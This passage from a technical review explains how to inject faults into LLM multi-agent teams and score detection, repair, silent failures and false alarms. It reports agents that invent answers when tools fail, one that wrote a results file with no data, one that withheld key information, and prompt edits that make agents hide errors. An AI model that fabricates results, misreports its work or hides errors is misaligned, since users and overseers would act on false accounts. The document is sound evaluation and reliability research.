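Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how each task uses the affected information. Tasks in the last three groups require explicit evidence for the final decision, which a message with missing content may lack. In a shopping task, the Worker may have made the purchase correctly before the fault alters the evidence that the team uses to confirm it. The failure rates therefore depend on the success criterion as well as the agents' behaviour. The comparison between groups is only descriptive, because their tasks differ in many ways.

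The effect of a fault also depends on whether the agents get another chance to obtain the lost information. In online shop administration tasks, the Worker repeatedly retrieves pages and tables. When one tool result went missing, chain and hierarchical teams still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 of these runs. The Worker later received another table in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. In the Reddit, office and software tasks, where the agents didn't look up the information again, no run succeeded after the same loss.

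Iannillo and colleagues found similar differences with single agents. Faulty tools lowered scores by 97% on tasks that needed live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversions. A model can convert miles to kilometres from memory, so it doesn't need the tool. A tester should therefore choose tasks that need the information the fault affects. The agents should be able to obtain that information again in some of these tasks but not in others.

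### Failures that the catalogues leave out

The three catalogues come from literature and technical standards, so they may not match what goes wrong in practice. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied teams of agents without injecting faults. Six experts read 150 traces and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. It agreed with human experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

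The nine most common modes account for about 91% of the labelled failures. The last column gives the nearest fault in the three catalogues, though most of these matches are loose:

| Observed failure mode | Share | Nearest injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Message returned to its sender |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | Wrong tool or wrong value |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | None |
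| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | Missing constraint |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Blind trust |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Blind trust |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | None |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Vague requirements |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | None |

The three modes without a counterpart make up 26% of the failures. Ignoring another agent's input, a rarer mode at 1.9%, also has none.

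Some injected faults, though, correspond to rare failure modes. An agent withheld important information in less than 1% of the labelled failures. In one case, an agent operating a phone app learned that the username had to be a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept sending an email address, and every login failed. Missing content, which did so much damage in Zhou and colleagues' tests, resembles this mode. But Cemri and colleagues ran their teams on benchmarks, where network faults are presumably uncommon, so their figures don't measure how often content goes missing in real use.

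The share of each failure type also depends on the system. One system tended to stop too early, while another mostly repeated steps. Most of the traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may fail in other ways.

A failure mode with no matching fault isn't always a gap in the tests, because the modes describe behaviour and several different faults could cause the same behaviour. For example, a team might repeat a step because a message got lost. For some modes, however, the tester can inject the behaviour directly. Replacing the Worker's message with a false announcement that the task is complete would test whether the Verifier detects that the team has stopped too early.

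A later study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,211 failed debates in which teams of agents discussed a question over several rounds, and compared failures with 500 successes. Mistakes alone didn't distinguish the two groups, since 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of debates in each group. But the agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and they held on to a mistaken view of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

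Pitre and colleagues also looked at debates in which only a minority of the agents started with the right answer. The minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of all debates and succeeded in 5.8%. None of the three catalogues includes premature agreement or suppressed minorities, which are perhaps better understood as responses to a fault than as faults. A tester could give most of the agents the same wrong answer in the first round and see whether the correct minority changes the group's answer.

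*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents act for different people and keep their information private. Some of these teams' failures are not among Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes because they arise only when agents have separate owners or private information. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds faults in guardrails, the checks that block forbidden inputs or actions. The three catalogues omit these faults too.

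### When a fault is representative

In the software engineering paper *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) consider an injected error realistic if the same error has occurred naturally in production or in a similar environment. They applied this test to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Their tool monitored an email server and a file-downloading program and recorded 84 million failed calls.

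Each error in their tests has three parts: the call, the error code and the rate at which it occurs. The call and the code come directly from the observations. The rate usually has to be higher than in normal use, and Zhang and colleagues raise it according to three rules:

- For a very rare error, use a low fixed rate, such as 1% of calls.
- For an error whose rate fluctuates, use the highest rate observed.
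- For a frequent and steady error, multiply the highest observed rate by a fixed factor, up to a limit of 100%.

Iannillo and colleagues did something similar for agents' tools. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to tools. A language model identified 14,829 reports of failures and classified them by type and duration. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 discussions to check the method, and a third settled their disagreements. The injector selected each combination of type and duration in proportion to its share of the reports. For instance, permanent explicit errors accounted for 9,075 of the 13,824 usable reports, so the injector selected them 65.6% of the time.

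Both methods favour faults that people or monitors notice. A monitor can count failed system calls because they return error codes, but a message with a missing line returns no such code. Users can report only the problems they recognise, and a brief fault may be gone before anyone can describe it. Iannillo and colleagues accept that public reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures, and they call their mix a stress test for that reason. Their mix also contains no truncated or partly missing results, although this kind of damage was among the most harmful in the tests by Zhou and colleagues and the developers of AgentChaos.

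Representativeness matters most when a tester combines the results for several faults into one figure. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

P(failure | fault) = Σ wᵢ × P(failure | fault i)

Here wᵢ is the share of fault i in the test. In Zhou and colleagues' software tasks, the Flat team failed in 3.1% of runs with altered content and in 100% of runs with missing content. A test with nine altered messages for every incomplete one would give a failure rate of 12.8%, and the reverse mix would give 90.3% for the same team and tasks. A tester who doesn't know the natural mix can report the failure rate for each fault separately, so users can apply the weights that fit their own system.

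## Delivering the fault and confirming that it arrived

Once a tester has chosen a fault, they need a way to put it into a running team. Suppose the four-agent team is looking for two book titles, and the tester wants the Verifier to receive evidence with one wrong title. The tester could instruct the Worker to make mistakes, alter the Worker's message before it reaches the Verifier, or tamper with the replies the Worker gets from its model and tools. To test a misdirected message, the tester could leave the evidence intact and send it to the wrong agent. These methods differ in how precisely they control the fault and in what else they change about the run.

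### Rewriting an agent's prompt

An agent's system prompt describes its role and rules, and the program sends it with every call to the model. Jia and colleagues edit this prompt before the program creates the agent. They might order the Verifier to accept everything from the Worker as absolute truth. To inject a fault into the user's instructions, they rewrite the request before the first agent reads it.

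This method needs no access to the messages between agents, but the added text stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. The method also controls only what an agent reads, not what it does. A Worker told to report one wrong title might report two or none, or might search less carefully.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, automated the method with a program called AutoTransform. A language model reads an agent's role description, identifies its task, and lists ways to get the task wrong without the other agents noticing. It then rewrites the description to include these errors while keeping the agent's normal functions. The rewritten agent should make errors by itself, but it sometimes made none. Huang and colleagues explain that the requirement to hide errors sometimes kept agents from making any, and that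 in long conversations agents lost track of the instruction to make errors and followed other agents' requests to correct them.

### Altering a message in transit

AutoInject, also by Huang and colleagues, changes an agent's messages after the agent has written them, without modifying the agent itself. The tester sets Pₘ, the probability that the program alters a given message, and Pₑ, the share of lines or sentences that it replaces in an altered message. A language model writes each faulty replacement based on the task, the type of error and the original sentence.

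By default, Pₘ is 1 and Pₑ is 0.2, so every message from the chosen agent has errors in a fifth of its sentences. If the Worker sends five sentences of evidence, one will be wrong. If the Verifier objects and the Worker sends the evidence again, the new message will also contain an error, so the Worker cannot repair the fault. With Pₘ at 0.2, the Worker could usually send a clean correction. But if it sends five messages in a run, there is a 33% chance that the program alters none of them.

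Huang and colleagues used both programs on six multi-agent systems and up to four kinds of task: programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. One agent in each system was faulty. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by:

| Model running the team | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 18.2 points | 11.3 points |

A tester who used only AutoTransform would conclude that teams running on GPT-4o are much less resilient than teams running on GPT-3.5. With AutoInject, the two look about equally resilient. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make hidden errors, so its faults were more severe. Both models are now old, but the problem will remain as long as models differ in how well they follow such instructions. Testers comparing models should therefore insert the errors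 directly.

Errors inserted at a set rate don't always reduce performance. In one debate system running on GPT-3.5, adding them with AutoInject raised the score for judging text by 12.1%.

If a message is altered in transit and each agent keeps its own record of the conversation, the Worker's record still contains the correct title. When the Verifier asks about the wrong title, the Worker may repeat the correct one. This is realistic for a message that the network or the surrounding software damaged, but less so for a Worker that misread a page, because that Worker would probably keep giving the wrong title.

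The position of the injection code also matters. Zhou and colleagues' code acts on a message after the sender has finished it and before the receiver reads it, and it doesn't touch the agents' models or tools. In one test of their Flat team, all 18 runs succeeded when the code corrupted only the evidence going through the Verifier, but none succeeded when it also corrupted the copy on the direct branch. A tester who placed the code before the two routes separate would corrupt both copies and might conclude that having a second route doesn't help.

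### When a language model writes the fault

Jia and colleagues use a second language model, guided by templates, to write seven of their 15 faults, because a simple rule can delete a field from a message but can't invent a plausible book title. The model might add a nonexistent tool to a plan, replace a fact with a false one, or turn "likely" into a definite statement. Fixed rules produce six others, including deleted conversation history, malformed tool requests and all the faults in message routing. The remaining two are the edits to agents' role descriptions.

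A language model that injects faults may write a mild one in one run and a severe one in the next, which adds variation unrelated to the team being tested. Suppose a tester runs two equally good teams ten times each, and both teams succeed in 90% of runs when the false evidence is easy to spot and in 30% when it is convincing. If the model writes seven easy versions and three convincing ones for one team, and the reverse for the other, their expected success rates are 72% and 48%, a gap of 24 points due only to the difference in faults. The model may also fail to write an error at all, for example by rewording a sentence without making it false.

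Testers can avoid much of this by writing the faults in advance, checking them and using the same ones for every team. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword the instructions once per benchmark, then stored the results for reuse. Messages that agents write during a run are harder to prepare for, because the Worker words its evidence differently each time. The tester can still choose the false title beforehand and have a rule substitute it for the true one.

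### Sending messages to the wrong place

When Jia and colleagues misdirect or repeat a message, its text stays intact, so the tester knows exactly what the injector did. But if the injector sends the Worker's evidence back to the Worker, the Verifier receives nothing, so the run contains both a returned message and a lost one. To find out which of them caused a failure, the tester needs further runs in which the message is lost but not returned. Repeating a message many times also gives the receiving agent's model more text to read, which makes each call more expensive and may distract the model from earlier information.

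### Intercepting calls to models and tools

AgentChaos injects faults into the network connection between the agents' program and the service that runs the language model. The tester switches on a fault before the run, switches it off afterwards and saves a trace of every call to the model. The agents' code stays unchanged, so the method suits systems whose code the tester can't easily edit.

This method damages the model's reply before the agent uses it. If the injector cuts off a reply in which the Worker lists its evidence, the shortened text enters the Worker's own record as something the Worker wrote, whereas altering the message in transit would leave that record intact. Targeting is also harder because agents don't take the same steps in every run. The model's third reply might contain a search request in one run and the final evidence in another.

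*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* introduced llmmas-otel, a tool that can select its targets by their role in the work. The developer first has to mark a few places in the system's code, such as the start of a phase, the sending and receiving of messages, and the calls to models and tools. A rule can then select, for instance, only messages from the Planner to the Worker during planning. At the marked places, the tool can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out, or return garbled output.

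### Counting the faults that arrive

A planned fault may never happen. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault, testing each of six faults on 100 tasks with three models, three topologies and three repetitions. The injector applied the fault in 15,882 of them. The other 318 runs, or 2.0%, ended before the agents reached the message at which the fault was due, and Zhou and colleagues excluded them when calculating the effects of faults.

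With so few missing faults, the correction hardly matters, but it can be large when the injection point comes late in the run. Suppose a tester plans to inject a fault into the tenth tool call of 100 runs, and only 60 runs get that far. Of those 60 runs, 30 fail, as do five of the 40 that ended earlier. The failure rate is 35% for all the planned faults and 50% for the applied ones, and only the second rate measures how well the team handles the fault.

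Leaving out runs that ended before the fault was applied also changes the sample, because those runs may involve easier tasks or tasks on which the team quickly gave up. If 95% of the faults reach one team and 60% reach another, the remaining runs may no longer cover comparable tasks. A tester should report both the planned and the applied faults for each team.

Zhou and colleagues confirm that a fault was applied by comparing the original message with the delivered one, or by checking the delivery record if the fault was meant to delay or drop the message. They don't use the task's outcome for this, since a team of agents may succeed despite a fault or fail for another reason. About 89% of the applied faults had a recorded effect further down the workflow. The rest reached their target but apparently changed nothing that mattered.

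Tracing tools can keep the necessary records. llmmas-otel uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. It records each operation, such as sending a message, in an entry called a span. If the tool injects a fault into an operation, that operation's span also records the type of fault, the rule that triggered it and the action taken. Runs with and without faults therefore produce the same kind of trace, so a tester can compare them step by step. Message spans also contain a digital fingerprint of the text, which changes if the text does.

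However, a precise record of the fault doesn't prove that the fault caused everything that followed. The llmmas-otel study paused a single model call or message for one second and measured how much longer the whole run took, running each of 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a two-agent demonstration, the average run took about 1.1 seconds longer after a delayed model call and 1.3 seconds longer after a delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger team of agents that develops software, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds.

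The developers attribute the large figures to delays that cascade through the team. But a one-second pause doesn't alter the text that the agents read, and ChatDev's conversations can vary in length even when no fault is injected. The medians were also much lower, at 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs must have raised the averages. Comparing one set of clean runs with another would show how much of the extra time was ordinary variation.

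### An injector that removes most of its own faults

Some faults disappear after the injector has triggered them. Rabanser and colleagues tested single agents with an injector that triggers a fault in 20% of calls. They write that the agent may then retry the operation. In the pseudocode in their appendix, though, the injector itself makes up to three further attempts before the agent receives anything. These attempts succeed with rising probability:

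| Attempt | Chance of success | Share of faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 70% |
| Second | 50% | 35% |
| Third | 70% | 10.5% |

The share of calls that end in a fault the agent can see is therefore:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

This is 2.1% of calls, about a tenth of the stated 20%. In the other 17.9%, the agent receives the normal result after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

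A run with ten calls has a 19% chance of at least one visible fault, compared with 89% if the injector delivered every fault to the agent. An agent that failed whenever it saw a fault, and otherwise performed as usual, would still keep 81% of its accuracy on these runs. On Princeton's tracker, fault robustness scores range from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight of the 15 agents score 1.00. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, an agent that never recovers from a visible fault could score within that range on ten-call runs, so the high scores are weaker evidence of recovery than the stated 20% fault rate suggests.

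Most of the visible faults are also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of them, and incomplete results make up only 5%. An agent would receive an incomplete result about once in 950 calls.

Automatic retries are realistic, since much ordinary software repeats a failed request before reporting an error. A test that includes them measures how well the agent and its software recover together. To measure the agent's own ability to recover, the tester should count the faults that remain after the retries and analyse the runs that contain at least one.

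### Why the moment of injection matters

The same fault can be harmless at one stage of a run and fatal at another. In their tests on online shop administration, Zhou and colleagues removed an action request, an observation or an evidence handoff. They compared only cases in which the clean run had succeeded and the fault had been applied at all three stages. The chain team had these success rates:

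| Model | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |

While the Worker is still browsing, it can often retrieve a lost observation again, and presumably it can also repeat a lost request. But it has stopped browsing by the time it hands over its evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs with a lost handoff in chain and hierarchical teams, and no agent called a tool again or sent the evidence a second time. Only the Flat team, which had another route for the evidence, usually survived this loss.

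A lost request is far more serious in other tasks. No run in the Reddit, office or software tasks succeeded after the Planner's request was lost. When the request to find the two book titles disappeared, for example, the Worker had nothing to do, and the later agents had no evidence to judge. The damage therefore depends on the task as well as the stage.

In the administration tasks, the chain may seem fairly robust if a tester removes only observations, but it never recovers when evidence is removed. A useful test therefore covers several stages, with results reported separately for each. It also helps to define the injection point by what happens there, such as "the first evidence from the Worker to the Verifier", rather than by message number, because the tenth message may serve a different purpose in each run.

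### The same error in a different place

Even when the fault, the task and the moment are the same, an agent's reaction can depend on where the error message appears in its conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied this with 13 open models, each working as a single agent. It used three kinds of error, each with a different correct response: the agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call after an error that names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

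An error normally appears in the tool's reply. When it appeared there, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call from the conversation and reported the same error in a note at the end of the user's message. With this change, those five models responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

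Moving the error out of the tool's reply could also make a model less likely to stop. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permission errors when they appeared in the tool's reply. Woo and colleagues then put the error in a note that told the model to inform the user. When they removed the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. A smaller Llama model had the same problem, and even the sentence "Do not call any tool again" did not make it stop.

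The software that ran the models gave identical output for identical input, so these differences came from the changes in the conversation, not from chance. The choice between the two notes mattered mainly for the Llama models, though. Without them, the average difference between the two was at most 0.2 percentage points. Most of the conversations were artificial. In 30 situations from real coding sessions, a note in a new user message raised the share of correct responses by 34 percentage points over the normal tool reply, but part of that gain may have come from the advice in the note.

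The effect also appeared in complete tasks. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. When their software added the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, six with each of two models. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. In the remaining runs, it wrote a results file even though it had no data.

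An injector can change the result of a test by presenting an error in an unusual way. The safest method is to make the tool call fail, as llmmas-otel does when it triggers a timeout, and let the agent's normal software report the error. If the tester writes an error message directly into the conversation, the message should have the same wording, position and sender as a real one. In a team, the Verifier may never see that message, only the Worker's account of what went wrong.

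## Scoring detection, repair and final success separately

A run with a fault can succeed because an agent detected the damage and repaired it, or because the damage did not matter. If the Worker's evidence arrives with a wrong book title, the Verifier may reject it and request a new copy. Or it may accept the wrong title, while the Decision agent gets the right one by another route. Both runs end with the same answer, so the tester has to score detection, local repair and final success separately.

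### Rates for each stage

Jia and colleagues define four rates, which they calculate for each type of fault:

robustness score = tasks that succeed with the fault / tasks that succeed without it

occurrence rate = runs in which the system detects a problem and responds / runs with the fault

local success rate = runs in which the response corrects the injected fault / runs with a response

success rate after a response = runs with a response that complete the task / runs with a response

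Of these, the occurrence rate is closest to a detection rate, but it counts a detection only if a visible response follows, such as a retry or a request for clarification. If the Verifier flags a title as doubtful and then passes it on, it has detected the fault, but the run doesn't count toward the rate.

Suppose a tester applies 190 faults to a team, one per run. The team detects 120 of them, responds each time, and repairs 90. Of the 120 runs with a detection, 84 succeed, and so do 20 of the other 70. The full count might look like this:

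| What the team did | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and repaired the fault | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Detected the fault but didn't repair it | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Didn't detect the fault | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 190 | 104 | 86 |

A second team also succeeds in 104 of 190 runs, but it detects only 30 faults. It repairs 24 of them, and 22 of those runs succeed, as does one run with a detection but no repair. The other 81 successes come from runs in which it noticed nothing. The rates for the two teams are:

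| Measure | Alert team | Unaware team |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 104/190 = 54.7% | 104/190 = 54.7% |
| Occurrence rate | 120/190 = 63.2% | 30/190 = 15.8% |
| Local success rate | 90/120 = 75.0% | 24/30 = 80.0% |
| Success rate after a response | 84/120 = 70.0% | 23/30 = 76.7% |
| Recovery (detection, repair and success) | 78/190 = 41.1% | 22/190 = 11.6% |
| Success without detection | 20/70 = 28.6% | 81/160 = 50.6% |

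The unaware team has a higher local success rate and success rate after a response because both rates leave out the faults a team misses. The unaware team may detect only the faults that are easy to repair. A tester who reported only these two rates would rank the teams in the wrong order. To correct this, the tester can multiply the occurrence rate by the local success rate, which gives the share of all faults that each team repaired. This share is 47.4% for the alert team and 12.6% for the unaware team.

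The four rates also don't determine how often a team recovers. The alert team repaired 90 faults and succeeded in 84 runs with a detection. From these totals alone, its recovery rate could be anywhere from 28.4% to 44.2%. The lower figure applies if all 30 runs with a detection but no repair succeeded, and the higher one if none did. A tester therefore has to record, for each run, both whether the team repaired the fault and whether the run succeeded.

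Success without detection may come from luck or from a sound design, such as a second route for the evidence. Either way, it can disappear when the fault changes. In one set of tests by Zhou and colleagues, the Flat team succeeded in every run with a fault, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The team still succeeded because the direct branch carried an undamaged copy, which wouldn't help if the fault reached that copy too. Adding a check on the evidence stopped agents from accepting wrong evidence but left the success rate at 100%, so a tester who looked only at success would have concluded that the check did nothing.

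### Deciding what counts as a detection

Some of Jia and colleagues' occurrence rates are hard to interpret as detection rates. When they told one agent to trust another unconditionally, MetaGPT had an occurrence rate of 100% and a success rate of 0%. They explain that a fault in an agent's prompt always triggers a prompt-level response. But the responses they list for this fault include fully accepting the false information, and an agent that does so has not detected the fault.

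In Table-Critic, one agent judges another's answers about tables. The same fault also had an occurrence rate of 100% in this team. With GPT-5 as the model, the judging agent accepted faulty reasoning without starting a correction in about 94% of the failed cases. The success rate after a response was 6.32%, identical to the robustness score. If every run counts as having a response, the two measures have the same denominator, so one adds no information to the other.

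The rate also depends on which part of the system the tester examines. When MetaGPT, running on DeepSeek-V3, received a false but plausible fact, its built-in mechanisms, such as automatic retries, responded in 5.5% of runs. Jia and colleagues report that the agents' own reasoning responded in 100% of runs, but the agents still solved only 23% of the tasks they had solved before.

To avoid this ambiguity, the tester can write down before the experiment which events will count as detection and which as repair. For the wrong book title, detection could mean that an agent rejects the evidence, requests it again or flags the title as doubtful before the final answer. Local repair could mean that the correct title replaces the wrong one in the evidence the Decision agent uses. Zhou and colleagues record whether a team reacted to a fault, but they don't count a reaction as recovery, because a reaction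 doesn't prove that the team found the problem, corrected it and restored its earlier state.

Programs can find some of these events in a trace, such as a repeated request. For the rest, researchers often use a language model as a judge. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 label the responses, and its labels closely matched human ones (Cohen's kappa 0.94). Agreement was lower in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), where two models sorted 216 single-agent runs by behaviour, such as drifting from the task or retrying in a loop. The two models agreed on 67% of the runs (kappa 0.58), but they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91) when they graded only the final answers against the known correct ones.

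A judge must also not see the injector's notes, because they reveal which fault was injected and where. *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes these notes from the trace before diagnosis and stores the fault's type and location separately.

Detection without repair also occurs in teams that no one has tampered with. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or tool flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Agents may still repair errors in other runs, since a run with a good repair would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

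### Losses caused by the fault

Some faulted runs would have failed anyway. To leave these out, Zhou and colleagues pair each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and set-up, and calculate a clean-conditional loss:

clean-conditional loss = pairs in which the clean run succeeds and the faulted run fails / pairs in which the clean run succeeds

Only runs in which the fault was applied count. Suppose that 160 of the alert team's 190 faulted runs have a successful clean partner, and that 100 of those 160 succeed despite the fault. The loss is 60/160, or 37.5%, and the robustness score is the remaining 62.5%. The team's overall failure rate is higher, at 86/190 or 45.3%, because it includes 26 failures in runs whose clean partner also failed. Selecting pairs by a single clean success can bias the result, because that success may have been lucky.

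### Silent failures

In the 11,022 faulted runs for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, silent failures made up 20.7% of failures and 15.6% of all runs. They excluded runs with incomplete records because a missing entry doesn't show that the agents missed the fault.

The two denominators can give opposite impressions of the same team. In a matched comparison, Zhou and colleagues found:

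| Team | Runs that fail | Runs that fail silently | Share of failures that are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.6% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 16.6% | 51.6% |

The Flat team fails silently slightly less often than the chain. Silent failures make up a much larger share of its failures, as the last column shows, because it avoids most of the other kinds, such as those that follow a lost message. Testers should therefore report silent failures as a share of all faulted runs, and give their share of failures as additional information.

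In the worked example, the alert team's 50 undetected failures would be silent if no program signalled an error either. They make up 26.3% of its runs and 58.1% of its failures. The unaware team would have 79 silent failures, or 41.6% of its runs and 91.9% of its failures.

### When a correct answer counts as a failure

All of these rates depend on the success criterion, and they can change a great deal if the delivered evidence must support the answer, as in the Reddit run. Suppose a fault removes evidence in 100 runs, no agent notices, and the team still gives the correct answer in 70 of them. The silent failure rate for these same runs is 30% if only the answer matters, but 100% if the evidence must also support it.

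The stricter criterion also requires the field that the missing-content fault removes, so a run with this fault can succeed only if the team restores the field or receives it by another route. This probably explains part of the high failure rate for missing content, including the failure of every software repair run with this fault. The rate isn't wrong, but it measures the loss of supported answers rather than correct ones.

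Whether a correct answer also needs support depends on how it will be used. Someone looking up a book title may need only the title, while an accountant signing off a figure needs to see its source. A tester can serve both by reporting supported correct answers, unsupported correct answers, and wrong answers separately.

### False alarms on clean runs

A team that raised an alarm in every run would detect every fault, so the tester also has to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs in which the team reports a problem. If the alert team raised an alarm in 115 of 190 clean runs (60.5%), its detection rate of 63.2% would be very weak evidence that it can recognize faults, because it would raise an alarm almost as often without a fault as with one.

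In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested programs that check a single agent's work on personal-assistant tasks after the agent has finished. They built 637 pairs, each with a faulted and a clean version of the same episode, and scored each checker by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a checker that always raises an alarm scores zero.

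| Checker | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Autorubric, with the trace | 84% | 13% | 71 points |
| Gandalf, with the trace | 74% | 7% | 67 points |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 36 points |
| Gandalf, without the trace | 52% | 43% | 9 points |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Autorubric, without the trace | 51% | 68% | −17 points |

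Agent-as-a-Judge would rank above Gandalf with the trace on detection alone, but it raises false alarms six times as often. When the agent's claims contradicted the final state of its environment, both Gandalf and Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even with the full trace. Sanayei and colleagues' Sauron accepts a claim only after checking it against the trace or the final state.

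Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives them equal weight, which is misleading when faults are rare. If 2% of 10,000 runs contain a fault, Sauron would raise 194 correct alarms on the 200 faulted runs and 196 false ones on the 9,800 clean runs. Gandalf with the trace would raise 148 correct alarms and 686 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. A tester should report both rates so that users can work out what share of alarms would be correct at their own fault rate.

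False alarms are also a problem for programs that watch an agent while it works. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), monitors of an agent's behaviour raised an alarm in 36% of healthy runs. A narrower check required every amount of money the agent stated to come from a tool result or a calculation using tool results. It caught an invented figure that the researchers inserted, and it raised no alarm in 25 healthy runs. With so few runs, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 11%.

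A false alarm can lead a team of agents to discard good work. Kaynar and colleagues first used a language model to reject final answers that looked invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. False alarms can also waste effort. Zhou and colleagues tested a protection that fetches the evidence again only if a check fails, which never happened in clean runs. A version that always fetched it again made two extra web requests in each clean run.

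### Actions that happen twice

A team can detect a fault, respond to it and complete the task, but still do harm along the way. Suppose the Worker orders a book and the shop's confirmation gets lost. If the Worker orders again, the customer may receive two books, and if it assumes the first order went through, the customer may receive none.

The usual defence is idempotency, which means repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. The Worker's software attaches an identifier to the order, and the shop ignores a second request with the same identifier. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this is sufficient.

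Xu collected 96 responses in which language models proposed actions for 24 invented cases. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket, and moving a case from one state to the next. The experiment replayed these proposals, so no model ran during the tests, and injected ten classes of fault into the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu compared seven versions of the software in 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux.

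A database on the receiving side recorded what actually happened, separately from the software's own log. By comparing the two records, Xu could identify outcomes that the log alone would not reveal:

- **Duplicate effect**: the action happened more than once.
- **Lost effect**: the software reports that the action is complete, but it never happened.
- **Orphaned effect**: the action happened, but the log has no final entry for it.
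- **Ambiguous outcome**: the software can't determine whether the action happened.

The main results were the same on both platforms:

| Version of the software | Duplicate effects after a crash or a repeated request | Ambiguous outcomes after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three simple versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

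Reconciliation means checking the receiving system after a crash to see whether the action took place. Without it, idempotency prevented every duplicate, but the software never determined whether the action had happened, so every crash remained unresolved. This version would still score perfectly on a measure of duplicates. In another comparison, Xu removed the functions that log an action before and after it happens, and successful recoveries fell from 300 to 200 out of 300.

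A check of the final state can miss duplicate actions. In an additional experiment with lost responses, the simple versions updated the ticket twice in all 17 trials of that action. The second update may leave the ticket unchanged, so a tester who inspected only the ticket could miss it. The simple versions never moved a case twice, because the receiving system checked its current state and refused the second request.

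The full version recovered safely, but it handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu injected faults into its record storage, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action as complete without a saved record. The trials also reused the same 24 cases on one computer at a time, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent trials would.

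### Answers that agents invent

When a tool fails, an agent can report that it has no answer or invent one. A success rate counts both as failures, but the invented answer is far more dangerous because the user may act on it.

Kaynar and colleagues measured the two separately in single agents. They gave four agents 30 tasks with files, databases, web requests and calculations, and injected nine types of fault. Every task had an alternative way to reach the answer and a known correct result. The 2,100 faulted runs ended as follows:

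| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Invented or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All agents | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave more than three times as many invented answers. A success rate can hide such differences. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% and 45.5%), but the share of invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

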